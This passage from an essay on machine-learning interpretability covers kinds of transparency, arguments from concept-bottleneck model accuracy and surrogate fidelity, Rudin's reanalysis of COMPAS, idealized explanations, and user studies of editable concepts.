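| Algorithmic transparency | Lipton | Predict how training behaves, such as whether it reaches a unique solution | Possible for a penalized readout on fixed scores, not for the encoder |
| Functional transparency | Creel | Know the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs | Known from scores to species, unknown from pixels to scores |
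| Structural transparency | Creel | Know how the code carries out that rule | Requires access to the code |
| Run transparency | Creel | Know what happened in one run, including the hardware and input data | Requires records of that run |

Lipton argues that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, because one with many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear readout for classifying birds that has 22,400 coefficients is a plausible example.

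Creel argues that functional, structural and run transparency can each exist without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon. A scientist who knows the algorithm and has read all the code would still miss the resulting errors.

Some philosophers don't define opacity by what a person knows. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that "opacity" can mean either a property of AI systems or the situation of the people dealing with them. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't arise from people's limitations. On either view, opacity concerns what happens between input and output, which a comparison of outputs doesn't cover.

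### Equal accuracy and unnecessary opacity

When a concept-based model matches a black-box model's accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that the black box's opacity was unnecessary. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The concept-based model is as accurate as the black-box model on the same test data.
2. Equal accuracy on these data means that it does everything users need from the black-box model.
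3. The people concerned can understand the concept-based model.
4. Therefore, they didn't need an opaque model for this task.

The experiments on accuracy gaps support only the first premise. The second fails when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 x-rays show a rare tumor, and each model is right on 950 of the 1,000. The black-box model finds all 20 tumors and makes its 50 mistakes on healthy patients, while the concept-based model misses 15 tumors and makes 35 other mistakes. Both are 95% accurate, but a hospital couldn't safely replace one with the other.

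The third premise fails for a CBM built on random projections, because nobody can tell what its scores mean. Leakage causes a milder version of the same problem.

COMPAS, the secret risk score used in US courts, comes much closer to satisfying all three premises, because a few short rules match its accuracy. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out that a judge could memorize such rules and apply them without a calculator. Rudin attributes the lack of simple alternatives partly to profit, because a company can't easily charge for rules that anyone can read. The argument supports replacing COMPAS if the courts need only a prediction of re-arrest, but the short rules don't show how COMPAS calculated anyone's score.

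The conclusion also applies only to using the finished model, not to building it. The mechanistic CBM and AnyBottle both relied on a black-box network to find or select their concepts. Their results show that people can use a concept-based model once it is built, but not that they could have built it without the black box. Rudin likewise accepts uninterpretable models for finding out what accuracy is achievable, but reports never having found a high-stakes application that required one in the end.

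### Matching outputs and understanding

A second argument goes from a surrogate to the model it imitates:

1. The surrogate reproduces the black-box model's outputs on nearly all test inputs.
2. A person understands the surrogate.
3. The surrogate uses the same information as the black-box model, in the same way.
4. Therefore, the person understands how the black-box model works.

People usually want to know what a model relies on, and that requires the third premise, which fidelity can't establish. The first two premises would be nearly enough if understanding meant only being able to predict the model's outputs on similar inputs.

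Rudin objects that if such an explanation were perfectly faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if users can't tell when it is wrong, they can't trust it.

A user who has access to both the surrogate and the original model can run them on the same case and compare their outputs, so disagreements are easy to detect. But the two models can also produce the same output for different reasons, which comparing outputs will not reveal. Even a surrogate that could replace the original in practice might therefore misrepresent how the original works. Rudin considers this the more important problem and illustrates it with COMPAS.

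The news organization ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race had a large coefficient even though the regression included age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score. The regression assumed a straight-line relationship with age. The COMPAS documentation also describes a straight-line relationship, but Rudin and colleagues found evidence against it. When they plotted the raw scores against age, the lowest scores at each age followed a curve, falling by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 per year after age 50.

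Overlooking such a curve can create an apparent effect of race. In an example with invented numbers, the true score depends only on age, but people in group A tend to be younger.

| Group | Age | People | True score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 6 | 5.75 |
| A | 40 | 1 | 2 | 2.75 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| B | 60 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

The best linear fit to these eight people is

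score = 8.25 − 0.15 · age + 0.5 · (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

A linear fit to the score has an R-squared of 0.96, yet it adds half a point for belonging to group A, which has no effect on the true score. A linear fit that leaves out the group also has an R-squared of 0.96. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the score uses group membership.

Black defendants in the Broward County data also tend to be younger. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder with four kinds of model, each with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the prediction error by at most about 3%.

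This undermines ProPublica's inference, but it doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race or close substitutes for it. A model that fits well without race is no better evidence of what COMPAS uses than one that fits well with race. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, and their models predicted the remainder poorly. They only hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't verify their reconstruction.

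To support the missing premise, researchers need other evidence, such as the model's code or experiments that change one input at a time. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

### When a simplified explanation is good enough

Fleisher thinks objections of this kind demand too much. Scientists often learn from models that deliberately misrepresent their subject. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why compressing a gas raises its pressure. Fleisher argues that a surrogate can likewise help people understand a black-box model, even if it computes its outputs differently and sometimes gets them wrong.

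This reply works for some questions but not for others. In the invented example, the linear surrogate has an R-squared of 0.96 and correctly indicates that scores fall with age. The straight line is a harmless simplification for that question, but it gives the wrong answer about group membership. A high R-squared therefore isn't enough, and a surrogate's user also needs evidence that its simplifications don't affect the question being asked.

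*SIDEs* (2024) proposes a framework for separating successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. It concludes that leading methods for ranking features by importance currently fall short, as do leading counterfactual methods, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different output. It also suggests remedies. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which draws on biomedical examples, is more optimistic, but it too requires acknowledging an explanation's approximations and putting it through rigorous empirical tests. The two papers differ more about how well current methods perform than about whether a simplified explanation can ever be useful.

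Scientists who want to learn about the world from a model need still more evidence. Oh and Jin, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a reliable model with a faithful explanation doesn't justify claims about how the modeled phenomenon works. The model and its explanation can suggest hypotheses, such as that swelling causes arthritis, but those hypotheses need outside evidence.

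### A bad fit and incomprehensibility

People may also draw the opposite conclusion from a bad fit:

1. A simple surrogate, such as a weighted sum of concepts, reproduces the black-box model's outputs poorly.
2. Every other description that people could understand would also fail.
3. Therefore, the black-box model is beyond human understanding.

The experiment supports the first premise, but the conclusion depends on the second, which is much harder to establish. Consider a model that receives a year and outputs 1 for a leap year and 0 otherwise. A linear regression on the year has an R-squared close to 0, although the rule is easy to state. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. With divisibility by 4, 100 and 400 as three yes-or-no concepts, a weighted sum is exact:

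output = c_4 − c_100 + c_400

This gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for 1900 and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for 2000. The regression failed because it used the wrong concept, not because the model was too complex to understand.

A surrogate can also fail on a simple rule because it can't represent interactions, as with the stairwell light. Even among surrogates that are sums of curves, one can succeed where another fails. Selbæk and Hammer found that, on real datasets, 48% of the results for the other explanation methods had a better fit than the sum of partial dependence curves.

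Nobody can test every understandable description, so the second premise usually remains a conjecture. Repeated failures with varied concepts and model types make it more plausible, but they are weak evidence of essential opacity in Humphreys's sense, which requires that people be unable to know the relevant elements. Humphreys notes that a new mathematical solution to a simulation's equations could remove opacity that exists today.

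A mismatch can even help people understand a system. Creel describes how cosmologists compared two software packages that were supposed to compute the same function. The differences helped them find coding errors that people in the field hadn't known about.

### A readable readout on an opaque encoder

A CBM with a linear readout needs no surrogate for its last step, but its concept encoder remains a black box. The encoder's backbone in Koh and colleagues' bird model has more than 20 million weights. A developer can trace every number through a network like this without learning why it classified an image as it did. Creel therefore considers such networks functionally opaque.

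Part of this problem is what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, which Fleisher describes as not knowing how a model's components relate to the features of the world that the model tracks. A concept's name is a claim about this link and can be wrong, so naming a concept doesn't by itself remove the uncertainty. For example, when Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept referred to, the concept embedding model's scores hardly changed.

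Fleisher adds that even complete knowledge of these links might not remove all opacity, because the features a network tracks may be too complex or oddly shaped for people to understand. For example, researchers may know exactly which images activate a concept from a sparse autoencoder and still find no short description that covers them.

The encoder's opacity matters less when users can check its outputs. A radiologist who sees a high bone-spur score can look for the spur on the x-ray and correct the score if it is wrong, without knowing how the encoder produced it. This works only if the concept is visible and clearly defined, and only if the radiologist checks the x-ray.

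### Evidence from people

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their measure shows what a fixed formula can extract from an explanation, not what a person can understand from it. Studies with people are therefore needed to find out whether readable concepts help.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such studies. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 people classified photographs as one of two sparrow species. The researchers chose emails because most people know them well but may disagree about concepts such as "time pressure", and sparrows because few people know them but most can see whether a bird has a striped chest.

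Each CBM had six concepts and a linear readout. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group received no help, and the other three saw either the model's predicted label, the label and the detected concepts, or the label and concepts that they could edit to see how the prediction changed. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten items for all three groups that received help, so differences between those groups can't come from the model's fit.

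| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant overall difference between them. Concepts seemed to help people notice the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of the time for those who saw only the label. On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, while the label-only group didn't. But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so the studies give only limited evidence that concepts help much more than the label alone.

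Participants generally used the editing feature as intended. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, where the concepts were vaguer, the figures were 22% and 9%. On sparrows, participants were right on 88% of the photographs for which they edited a concept and on 79% of the others. On emails, editing made no significant difference to accuracy.

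About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. This comparison is weaker than the original one, because people who choose to edit may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same exclusion didn't raise accuracy on emails. The evidence is still weak (p = 0.049).

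The sparrow study also shows that visible concepts don't fully protect people from a model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who could edit the concepts were right 60% of the time. The reported averages imply that people without help were right about 69% of the time on such photographs, though the difference wasn't significant.

Conditions in the sparrow study were favorable. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. A task with 200 species would need many more concepts, probably more than people can comfortably use.

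These studies measured whether people noticed wrong concepts, corrected them, and made better final decisions, none of which fit statistics can measure. They also measured trust, and in both studies participants who had edited concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. That may be a reasonable response to seeing its errors. But the studies didn't ask participants to explain the model or predict its outputs, so better decisions don't establish that they understood it.

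Bogani and colleagues review earlier evidence, which comes from much smaller studies. Das and colleagues (2023), with 15 people per group, found that concept-based explanations improved performance in two game-like tasks. Participants played without help before and after a session with explanations, so the study tested the explanations as training, not as support during a decision. Furby and colleagues (2025) studied CBMs directly, with 13 people per group playing blackjack, and found some evidence that editing concepts helps, especially when the model is less accurate. They also tested people with dermatology expertise on a realistic image task, but every participant could edit the concepts, so the results can't separate the benefit of the concepts from that of the model's predictions.
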